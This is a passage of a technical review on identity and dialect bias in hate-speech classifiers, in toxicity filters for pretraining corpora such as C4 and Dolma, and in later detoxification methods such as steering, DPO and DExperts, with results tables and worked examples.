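| Stormfront | None | 53.7 | 11.5 | 73.1% |
| Stormfront | Direct | 51.5 | 3.8 | 83.7% |
| Stormfront | None, after training on Gab | 55.8 | 8.3 | 77.0% |
| Stormfront | On Gab only | 56.4 | 6.9 | 81.2% |

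The direct repair reduced bias most but lowered the F1 score by 6.2 points on Gab and 2.2 on Stormfront. The upstream repair reduced bias less but kept or improved the F1 score. On the templates, most of its benefit came simply from training on a second dataset. For Gab, ordinary transfer reduced the equality difference from 20.0 to 14.0, and the upstream repair reduced it to 12.2. The repair itself helped more on the news sentences, where it improved on ordinary transfer by 8.6 and 4.2 points, but the larger improvement is uncertain because the results on Gab varied by 5 to 11 points between runs.

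For dialect bias, upstream repair worked slightly better than direct repair. Jin and colleagues repaired a model on the Founta tweets, then fine-tuned it on the Davidson tweets. The resulting model left 81.2% of a separate collection of African American English (AAE) tweets unflagged, compared with 78.8% without any repair and 77.5% with direct adversarial repair. Accuracy hardly changed. Jin and colleagues treated all the AAE tweets as harmless, though not quite all of them are.

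Debiasing one upstream model can reduce several biases in the classifiers fine-tuned from it, but not reliably. Debiasing on Gab and Founta together reduced both identity-term bias and dialect bias in the final classifiers. With Stormfront in place of Gab, most measures of identity-term bias did not improve. A developer who downloads a "debiased" model therefore still has to test it for bias after fine-tuning.

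Steed and colleagues found little benefit from repairs before fine-tuning, but they regard their result as compatible with that of Jin and colleagues, since both show that fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned earlier. The repairs also differed in timing and purpose. Jin and colleagues repaired the model while it was learning to detect hate speech, whereas SentDebias changes general representations without targeting a particular task.

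### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still adjust its output. Baldini and colleagues tested two methods originally developed for tabular data. One changes some of the classifier's decisions, with probabilities chosen to make two groups' error rates as equal as possible. The other transforms the classifier's scores and lets the developer decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups. In one case, such an adjustment halved the gap in equalized odds for comments that mention religion and reduced accuracy by only 2%.

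The adjustment is easy to repeat whenever the classifier changes. But it uses only the classifier's scores, so it cannot separate toxic from harmless comments that the classifier has ranked wrongly.

### Broader coverage with synthetic data

Developers can now generate examples for many groups much more cheaply than when Dixon and colleagues started collecting harmless comments. For *PersonaHate*, eight language models wrote positive and negative monologues about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, some of them based on real hateful posts from the forum 4chan. Six automatic judges labelled the texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four agreed. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for each group. It combines two earlier methods by supplying harmless texts about every group and equalising the share of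 hateful texts across groups.

The researchers used it to fine-tune a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and tested 12 groups on which the model had originally done badly. They compared training on one group at a time with training on all 34.

| F1 score (*PersonaHate*) | No fine-tuning | Target group only | All 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
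| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of 12 groups | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

For each of the 12 groups, training on all groups worked better than training on that group alone. The researchers attribute this to patterns of abuse that recur across groups, but training on all groups also used more data, 67,000 texts compared with about 2,000 for a single group.

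Gains were much smaller in a separate experiment that used another model, DeBERTa-v3, and held the amount of training data constant. With 2,000 texts from eight generators, going from one group to 34 raised the average F1 score on four benchmarks by 0.4 points according to the paper's text and by 1.8 according to its table. With 10,000 texts from one generator, going from five groups to 34 added 6.7 or 2.3 points, again depending on which figures are right. The paper also reports a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but this equals the difference in the table between a model trained on 2,000 texts and one trained on 10,000. Broad coverage probably helps, but much of the 24-point advantage in the first experiment may come from the extra data.

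Further training on *PersonaHate* had mixed effects on existing detectors. It raised the average F1 score of Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector already trained on 13 hate speech datasets, from 78.5 to 79.0, but lowered its score on the Davidson tweets from 90.8 to 84.6. A developer whose site resembles Twitter could therefore end up with a worse detector even though the average score improved.

Training on equal numbers of examples did not make Qwen perform equally well on every group either. After training on all 34 groups, its F1 scores on the 12 groups still ranged from 67.1 for Asian people to 87.9 for immigrants. The scores do not show whether its remaining weakness for gay people comes from missing abuse or from flagging harmless comments as hateful. The automatic judges may also contribute to this weakness. Their labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 87% of a sample of 400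 texts, but overall agreement can hide a bias against particular groups, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn that bias.

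## Filtering toxic text out of a pretraining corpus

A corpus filter can make the same mistakes as a moderation tool, but they are harder to notice. A blogger doesn't find out when a developer drops her page from a training corpus, so she can't complain as she could about a deleted comment. Many developers also disclose little about what they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and pretraining corpora. Many of the recent reports describe filtering only in general terms, and those for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful content. Most of the evidence about filtering therefore comes from a few public filters and corpora.

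### How the filters work

Suppose a Black lesbian writes a 600-word blog post about her wedding. It includes the sentences "My mama be telling everybody her daughter is gay", "We met in a sex education class" and "Now I'm married to a nurse". Nothing in the post is toxic, but each common filter could remove some or all of it.

The simplest filter is a *word list*. The makers of C4, a web corpus used to train Google's T5 and other models, deleted every page that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which later papers call the Shutterstock list. The list includes "sex", so this filter would delete the whole wedding post. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "sex" was one of the list's five most frequent matches in web text. They also tested a list of hate terms drawn from Hatebase. That list would flag the sentence about the nurse because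 it includes "married to", which was one of its five most frequent matches.

With a *toxicity classifier*, the outcome depends on the cut-off. Suppose the classifier scores the sentence about the mother at 0.55 and the rest of the post below 0.1. If the developer deletes individual sentences, as Dolma's developers did, a cut-off of 0.5 removes only that sentence. The training text then still describes a wedding but no longer shows that the bride is gay. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps the whole post.

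To build a *quality filter*, a developer typically trains a small classifier to tell trusted text, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, then discards pages that don't resemble the trusted text closely enough. The filter doesn't check for toxicity. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes newer versions in which a language model grades pages against a written definition of quality. The wedding post is chatty and partly in AAE, so it may score badly. It could also fail an earlier language check. C4 kept only pages that a program identified as English with a probability of at least 0.99, and such programs are unreliable for minority dialects.

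A *web address blacklist* removes every page from the sites it lists, regardless of the text. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, was filtered with a blacklist compiled semi-automatically. If it listed the wedding post's blogging platform because many blogs there were pornographic, it would remove the post too. None of the studies below measured removals by group for this kind of filter.

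### The word list behind C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made it possible to study the effect of C4's word-list filter by releasing the corpus with and without it. The filter removed 7.6% of documents, reducing the total from 395 million to 365 million, and 21% of tokens, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

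Long pages are more likely to be deleted because a single match is enough. If each word has a chance *p* of being on the list, and a page has *n* words, then:

P(page deleted) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one word in every 10,000 is on the blocklist, a filter that deletes any page containing a listed word has a 4% chance of deleting a page of 430 words and a 13% chance of deleting one of 1,400 words. This model is rough because swear words cluster in real text, but it explains why a long interview or forum thread is more likely to be deleted than a short notice on the same subject.

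Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text in AAE and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later found that the list reduced the number of AAE documents in C4 from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, about five times the rate for all documents.

That 37% depends on a weak dialect detector, the same census-based model that earlier studies had used on tweets. Deas and colleagues had three AAE speakers read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out. The readers found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts the detector had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But the readers found AAE more often in the texts the word list had removed than in those it had kept, which suggests that the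 list removed genuine AAE at a higher rate than 37%.

### Removal rates for women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared filters on the same text, using five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl. They identified the people named in the documents and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

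| Filter (Stranisci and Hardmeier) | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, cut-off 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
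| Quality: resembles OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. This is clearly true of the C4 list, profanity-check and Dolma's classifier, which removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for men, but for Perspective the difference is about four mentions out of 22,000.

Even the clear differences barely changed the make-up of the samples. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the C4 word list. Most of the imbalance therefore existed before any filter ran, although part of it comes from Wikidata, which covers more men than women. The OpenWebText filter, which favours pages like those Reddit users had recommended, raised women's share to 24.7%.

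Some of the removals were probably intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full samples. For men, the occupations hardly changed. Developers may want to remove pornography, but doing so will reduce the number of women mentioned unless other text about women replaces it.

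The C4 figures are also too low for C4 itself, because Stranisci and Hardmeier deleted single sentences, while the makers of C4 deleted whole pages. The test counts only people notable enough for Wikidata, so it would not detect the loss of the wedding post.

In the 2026 audit that found a large gap between transgender and cisgender people, Stranisci and colleagues searched for group names as well as individuals. They report that the C4 word list had a flag rate of 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men, and 99.3% for Central Americans and 46.4% for Western Europeans. Dolma's classifier had a much smaller gap between women and men (25.5% and 23.5%), and it flagged Central Americans less often than Western Europeans (8.1% and 29.0%).

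The audit calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of its four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people, and the word list flags 50 in each set, or 0.5%. If the other filters flag 15 more about transgender people and 50 more about cisgender people, the list accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about transgender people (50 of 65) but 50% of those about cisgender people (50 of 100). The published figures, 76.8% and 48.5%, are close to these. The real removal rates may well differ between the groups, but measuring them requires the number of sentences about each group before filtering.

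The audit gives better evidence of what filters get wrong. Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart, which one annotator wanted to keep as health information. All four filters passed an advertisement for webcam sex that an annotator would have removed for objectifying sex workers. The two annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

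### Filters on dialect and slang

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus. They compared documents that the dialect detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAE with an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents lower scores on average, which makes removal more likely. The experiment applied no cut-off, so it did not measure removal rates.

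The first experiment also inherits the detector's errors. In C4, the detector was least accurate at these high probabilities, where 23% to 31% of the texts contained AAE. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents were something else, and it would be reasonable for a quality filter to reject lists of search terms. A second experiment avoided this problem by using texts from known sources: transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. This experiment had no White-aligned texts of the same kinds, so it can't separate a filter's response to dialect from its response to genre.

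The same uncertainty affects a comparison of two published corpora. Deas and colleagues' detector labelled about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as AAE. The share was roughly thirty times lower, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only text that a classifier rated as educational. A filter for educational text will discard most casual writing in any dialect, and nobody has counted how much casual White-aligned English this one discarded.

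It is unclear whether using Wikipedia as the model of good writing makes quality filters more biased. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites research in which filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. But two of the three filters that did not penalise African American English in Deas and colleagues' test used Wikipedia as their reference, so the reference text alone does not reliably predict how a filter treats dialect.

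Quality filters are also poor at removing abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but only 9.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the harmful ones. Both filters therefore increased the proportion of harmful sentences in the corpus, the OpenWebText filter by about a quarter.

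The best test for slang uses sentences judged by people. *SLAyiNG* has 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang, covering more than 500 terms, from Reddit, podcasts, and film and TV subtitles. The 7.81% false positive rate mentioned earlier for Dolma's classifier is for a cut-off of 0.5. Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some without slurs scored as high, such as those with "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family". Many such terms come from African American and Latino drag communities.

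The researchers also tested classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The results imply that Dolma's classifier caught 116 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 25 of the harmless ones. A version of HateBERT caught 316 and wrongly flagged 121.

A much larger share of the text in a web corpus is harmless than in this test set. If 1% of sentences with queer slang were harmful, Dolma's classifier would delete about 21 harmless sentences for each harmful one it deleted, and HateBERT would delete about 38. These ratios apply only to text with queer slang, which is a tiny part of a web corpus.

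### Mentions, authorship and the remaining mix

A filter can harm a group's representation by leaving fewer mentions of the group, fewer texts by its members, or a worse mix of texts about it. Suppose a crawl has 100 pages that mention lesbians, of which 40 are pornographic, 40 are ordinary and 20 are politely hostile. A word list deletes 35 of the pornographic pages, 15 of the ordinary ones and one of the hostile ones. This leaves 49 pages, about half the original number. The pornographic share falls from 40% to 10%, but the hostile share rises from 20% to 39%. The removal rate alone would not show either change.

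| Study | Mentions | Texts by members | Remaining mix | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | LGBTQ+ identities | AAE, by detector | Sentiment near "Jewish" and "Arab" | Compared one model's bias with C4 |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Named people | No | Toxic share after quality filters | No |
| Deas and colleagues | No | AAE, by detector and annotators | Authenticity and stereotypes | No |
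| Stranisci and colleagues | Gender and region | No | No | No |
| *SLAyiNG* | No | Queer slang | No | Correlation with filter scores |
| Welbl and colleagues | No | No | No | Trained models at three cut-offs |

Dialect and slang are imperfect signs of who wrote a text. Annotators judged that 51% of the filtered C4 texts in which they recognised AAE were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have a human author, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. At least 12% of the AAE documents in filtered C4 shared passages with hip hop lyrics, which are a narrow sample of how people talk.

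The word list removed much of the AAE from C4, but Deas and colleagues' data suggest that the AAE left behind was less often inappropriate or stereotyped. Their annotators considered 28.9% of these remaining texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both proportions were higher without the list. This improvement is uncertain because the annotators agreed little on what was inappropriate and no better than chance on what was stereotyped.

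Dodge and colleagues also compared the tone of paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and "Arab". Among words with a positive or negative tone, 73.2% were positive in the "Jewish" paragraphs and 65.7% in the "Arab" ones. A question-answering model showed the same preference when it had to choose, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. The gap in tone was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources affects it. Dodge and colleagues did not measure the gap before and after filtering, so the result isn't evidence that filters caused it.

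### Effects on trained models

Welbl and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that filtering affects what a model learns about different groups. They started with C4, which had already been filtered with the word list, and removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each version and measured its loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately.

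The model trained on unfiltered C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than White-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened that gap too.

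Stricter filters left less training data, and Welbl and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a corpus randomly cut to the same size. However, they saw no signs that the smaller corpora caused overfitting, and a shortage of data would not obviously hurt a model's performance on text about actresses more than on text about actors. Xu and colleagues found similar unequal damage when they detoxified models after training.

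*SLAyiNG* tested whether the scores Dolma's filters gave queer slang terms were related to how well a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing those terms. Toxicity scores did not correlate significantly with prediction, but quality scores did, with the model doing worse on terms that the quality filter rated low. The researchers suggest that quality filters, rather than toxicity classifiers, may be why models lack queer slang. But rare or irregular wording could cause both a low quality score and poor prediction, even if the filter had removed nothing. A convincing test would compare two models, one trained with the quality filter and one without.

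A model can handle a group's language badly without being more biased against that group. Across 25 small models trained on different corpora, those that predicted queer slang worse tended to show less bias on WinoQueer, a test of anti-queer stereotypes, although the correlation was weak (−0.34) and not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that corpora rich in queer slang also contain a lot of hostile text about queer people. If so, a developer who measures only stereotypes could choose a filter that removes both the hostility and the community's own language.

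### Choosing a filter and reporting its effects

The choice of filter should depend on what the developer wants to remove. For insults and hate, a toxicity classifier with a high cut-off is a better default than a word list, because it can use context and removed less than 1% of the mentions of each group in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test. However, it misses a lot of toxic text, as Dolma's classifier did on queer slang. Adding another classifier catches more abuse but also adds its false positives. The overlap between classifiers can be small. For example, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

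A word list takes little compute and may be adequate for filtering pornography if the developer drops ambiguous entries such as "sex". Deleting a page only when listed words exceed a set proportion of its text would also stop the filter from penalising long pages, though none of these studies tested that rule. Developers shouldn't rely on quality filters for safety, though they may serve other purposes.

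Welbl and colleagues' figures show how quickly a lower cut-off increases the losses.

| Perspective cut-off | Share of C4 documents removed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 78% |

Perspective's scores estimate the probability that a text is toxic. The strictest filter deletes documents that score 0.06, which are 94% likely to be harmless by the classifier's own estimate. Other classifiers use different scales, so a developer cannot apply the same cut-off to all of them. It is safer to read a sample of texts just above each candidate cut-off, separately for each group, and choose the lowest cut-off at which most of the removals are justified for every group.

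The developer should then report a removal rate for each group:

Removal rate(g) = texts of group g removed ÷ texts of group g before filtering

Dividing this rate by the rate for the whole corpus makes filters of different strictness comparable. For AAE and the C4 word list, the ratio is 37.2 ÷ 7.6, or 4.9. Mentions and dialect need separate rates, and a dialect rate should come with the dialect detector's accuracy. The report should also give the loss in tokens, since the C4 list removes almost three times as large a share of tokens as of documents. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish such rates with their word lists. Few do anything similar, but Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

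A high removal rate may be justified if much of the text about a group is abuse or pornography, so the most informative figure is the removal rate among harmless texts. Measuring it requires people to read a sample taken before filtering. With 200 harmless texts per group, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rate of 37% but not to reliably distinguish 5% from 8%. The readers should also classify texts sampled before and after filtering as friendly, neutral or hostile, to see whether the mix has worsened for any group.

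## Deciding whether to keep toxic text and detoxify the model later

A developer can leave some toxic text in a corpus and correct the trained model instead of filtering the text out. The correction may change the model's weights, as fine-tuning does, or intervene only while the model generates text. A developer can adjust a correction fairly quickly, whereas restoring deleted text means training again. Filtering and later correction usually rely on the same toxicity datasets, so correcting the model later does not avoid their biases.

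### What a model loses without toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, another public corpus. For their toxicity experiments, they deleted documents that Perspective scored above a cut-off. They then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic text and to answer questions. The table gives the percentage change in each result compared with a model trained on unfiltered C4.

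| Documents deleted from C4 | Data left | Toxicity detection | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

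At the strictest cut-off, most of the loss in detection was on DynaHate, a deliberately difficult hate speech dataset. The score on its last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the ToxiGen score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The smaller losses are less certain because Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. But detection also got steadily worse with stricter filtering of the Pile, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

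The fall in question answering is harder to interpret because stricter filters also left less data, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a model on a randomly reduced corpus for comparison. A quality filter that left 73% of C4 improved question answering by 1.2%, so removing data does not always hurt. But that filter removed different text, so it remains unclear whether the toxic text itself was useful.

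Some text with high toxicity scores is valuable for other reasons. Books had the most profane and sexual content in the Pile, but they also scored high for quality. Training without them reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

These cut-offs removed far more than the same ones would have for Welbl and colleagues, where a cut-off of 0.5 would have removed only 0.6% of documents. The word list had already removed text from their copy of C4. The percentages in the table also seem to count tokens rather than documents, and toxic documents tend to be long.

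Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise toxicity detection during pretraining and leave control of the output to later methods.

### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each level. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, a shortage of ordinary text could not distort the comparison.

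Their main correction, called inference-time intervention or steering, changes the model's internal activity as it writes. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that pass information between words, and each produces a list of numbers. For each head, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to separate toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones. A direction in the space of these numbers then represents toxicity. They picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their numbers the opposite way as the model wrote:

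new activation = old activation − strength × toxicity direction

The model's weights stay the same, so an operator can change the strength or switch the steering off.

Without correction, the models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then increased again, but it stayed lower than in the steered model trained only on C4. In the table, toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common fine-tuning method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

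| Correction | 4chan share | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
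| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The same steering strength does more damage to the model trained with 4chan data, so comparing rows with similar loss is fairer. Medium steering with 4chan data gives a loss of 2.85, and strong steering without it gives 2.88. At these settings, the model with 4chan data is much less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The choice of heads depended on ToxiGen statements, which may be why the advantage is larger there.

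The DPO result is more persuasive because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half with almost no change in loss. The 4chan data helped much less with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (25.8 against 28.0).

Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity score, 2.6, but it damaged the model, raising its perplexity by 84%. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that after researchers edited models' weights to prevent unsafe answers, most of the models lapsed into severe repetition, which safety checks classed as safe. Perspective could also give repetitive text a low toxicity score, because repeating a harmless phrase doesn't make it toxic.

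### Why more toxic data might help

Li and colleagues explain their result by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions, and a rare concept may end up sharing one with something common and unrelated. Steering against the rare concept then disturbs the common one too. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

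Entanglement(i) = maximum over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. The value is 0 if vᵢ is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

They tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. The patterns they made rare were more entangled than the rest, but became less so, approaching the average, as examples of them became more common. For Olmo-1B the evidence is indirect. Probes separated toxic from harmless statements more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text, and more of its attention heads had unusually accurate probes. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain in accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

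A model that separates toxic from harmless statements more easily may not separate toxicity from identity more easily. Li and colleagues also trained probes on Jigsaw comments and listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction. The list for the model trained only on C4 includes "Gay", and the list for the model trained with 4chan data includes "Jew" and "Jews", along with "stupid" and "worst". Steering used different probes, so the lists do not prove that it suppresses these words, but they are a good reason to check whether a steered model can write normally about Jewish people.

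Li and colleagues did not report such a check. ToxiGen's toxic prompts cover 13 groups, but they gave only overall results, without separate figures for any group or for AAE. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour changes others systematically and very unevenly, so an average is a poor guide to the effect on each group. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, removing toxic sentences reduced stereotypes in small models, so a model trained on 4chan data could insult people less often after steering and still show stronger stereotypes about them.

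The experiment also tests a different decision from the one most developers face. Li and colleagues added concentrated abuse from 4chan to C4, a corpus already filtered with a word list, whereas a developer who drops a filter gets back a mixture of abuse, pornography and harmless text. None of the models was trained on the AAE documents that the word list had removed, and 4chan posts would not replace them. Results from one model size and one forum cannot support the paper's claim to give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter.

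### How later correction inherits bias

The best evidence against relying on later detoxification comes from Xu and colleagues, who applied four methods to GPT-2 medium. The simplest was fine-tuning on harmless comments. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it generates text. GeDi combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments. Output filtering generates ten continuations and uses a classifier to pick the least toxic. All four methods used toxicity labels from Civil Comments.

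Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, including AAE tweets, equivalents in White-aligned English, and tweets that mention minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those with identity terms. Perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at high strength.

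Crowd-workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often for AAE prompts as for White-aligned ones. Some of the general decline in quality was probably because the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets.

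The formula for another method, DExperts, helps explain why stronger detoxification makes the bias worse. It uses an "expert" model fine-tuned on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones:

P(next word) ∝ P_base × (P_expert ÷ P_anti-expert)^α

The constant α sets the strength of the detoxification. By the earlier estimate, "gay" is about 13 times as frequent in toxic Wikipedia comments as in harmless ones. Suppose the two fine-tuned models reproduce that ratio after "My brother is". With α at 1.5, the method divides the probability of "gay" by 13^1.5, or about 47, compared with a word equally common in both kinds of comment. If the original model gave "gay" and "tall" a probability of 2% each, "gay" would fall to about 0.04%. With α at 2, the divisor would be 169. Real models take context into account, so the effect will often be smaller, but for any ratio above 1, the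 divisor grows exponentially with α.

Welbl and colleagues compared later correction with filtering directly, again by the probability that Perspective finds at least one toxic output in 25.

| Method | Probability of toxicity, harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.25 |
| Strictest corpus filter | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.05 |
| Strictest corpus filter and output filter | 0.01 |

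The output filter, which picked from up to four continuations, did better than deleting 78% of the corpus. The strict corpus filter also raised the model's loss to about that of a model a third its size, and a toxicity classifier built on the filtered model had an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.78. The damage to AAE and text about minorities, described in the previous section, occurred in these filtered models, so it is evidence against strict filtering. Only Xu and colleagues show the same harm from later correction.

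The output filter seemed to treat groups evenly, raising the loss by 0.09 to 0.13 for each, but Welbl and colleagues prove that this measure can hide severe bias. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most:

maximum increase in loss = −ln(ε) ÷ n

If a filter rejects 99% of texts that mention gay people and accepts all others, the loss per token on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6 ÷ 100, or 0.046, even though the filter has removed almost every mention. A developer therefore has to count such mentions in the system's output as well as measure its loss.

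### Evidence from newer models

The models in these 2021 experiments could only continue a text, and it isn't clear whether anyone has repeated either experiment on a current instruction-tuned model. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) replicated DExperts, but on GPT-2 Small. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 4.2% of the original model's continuations and to none of those produced with DExperts. On ToxiGen prompts, which express prejudice politely, 1.5% of the outputs with DExperts scored above 0.5.

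Surana and colleagues take the 1.5% as a sign that the method handles implicit hate less well. But they had no uncorrected model for comparison on ToxiGen, and Perspective may have missed politely worded abuse. DExperts raised the time per output from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. On ToxiGen it took 3.2 seconds. They attribute the longer time to harder prompts, but outputs on ToxiGen could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which would account for most of the increase. They do not report results by dialect or group.

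Developers now usually reduce toxicity by training models on human preferences, often with a reward model that scores answers and so plays much the same role as a toxicity classifier. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on AAE texts and tended to score them lower. It also summarises work by Hofmann and co-authors in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. The mechanism that Xu and colleagues identified may therefore persist in newer methods, although these findings do not measure its effect on the quality of answers to AAE speakers.

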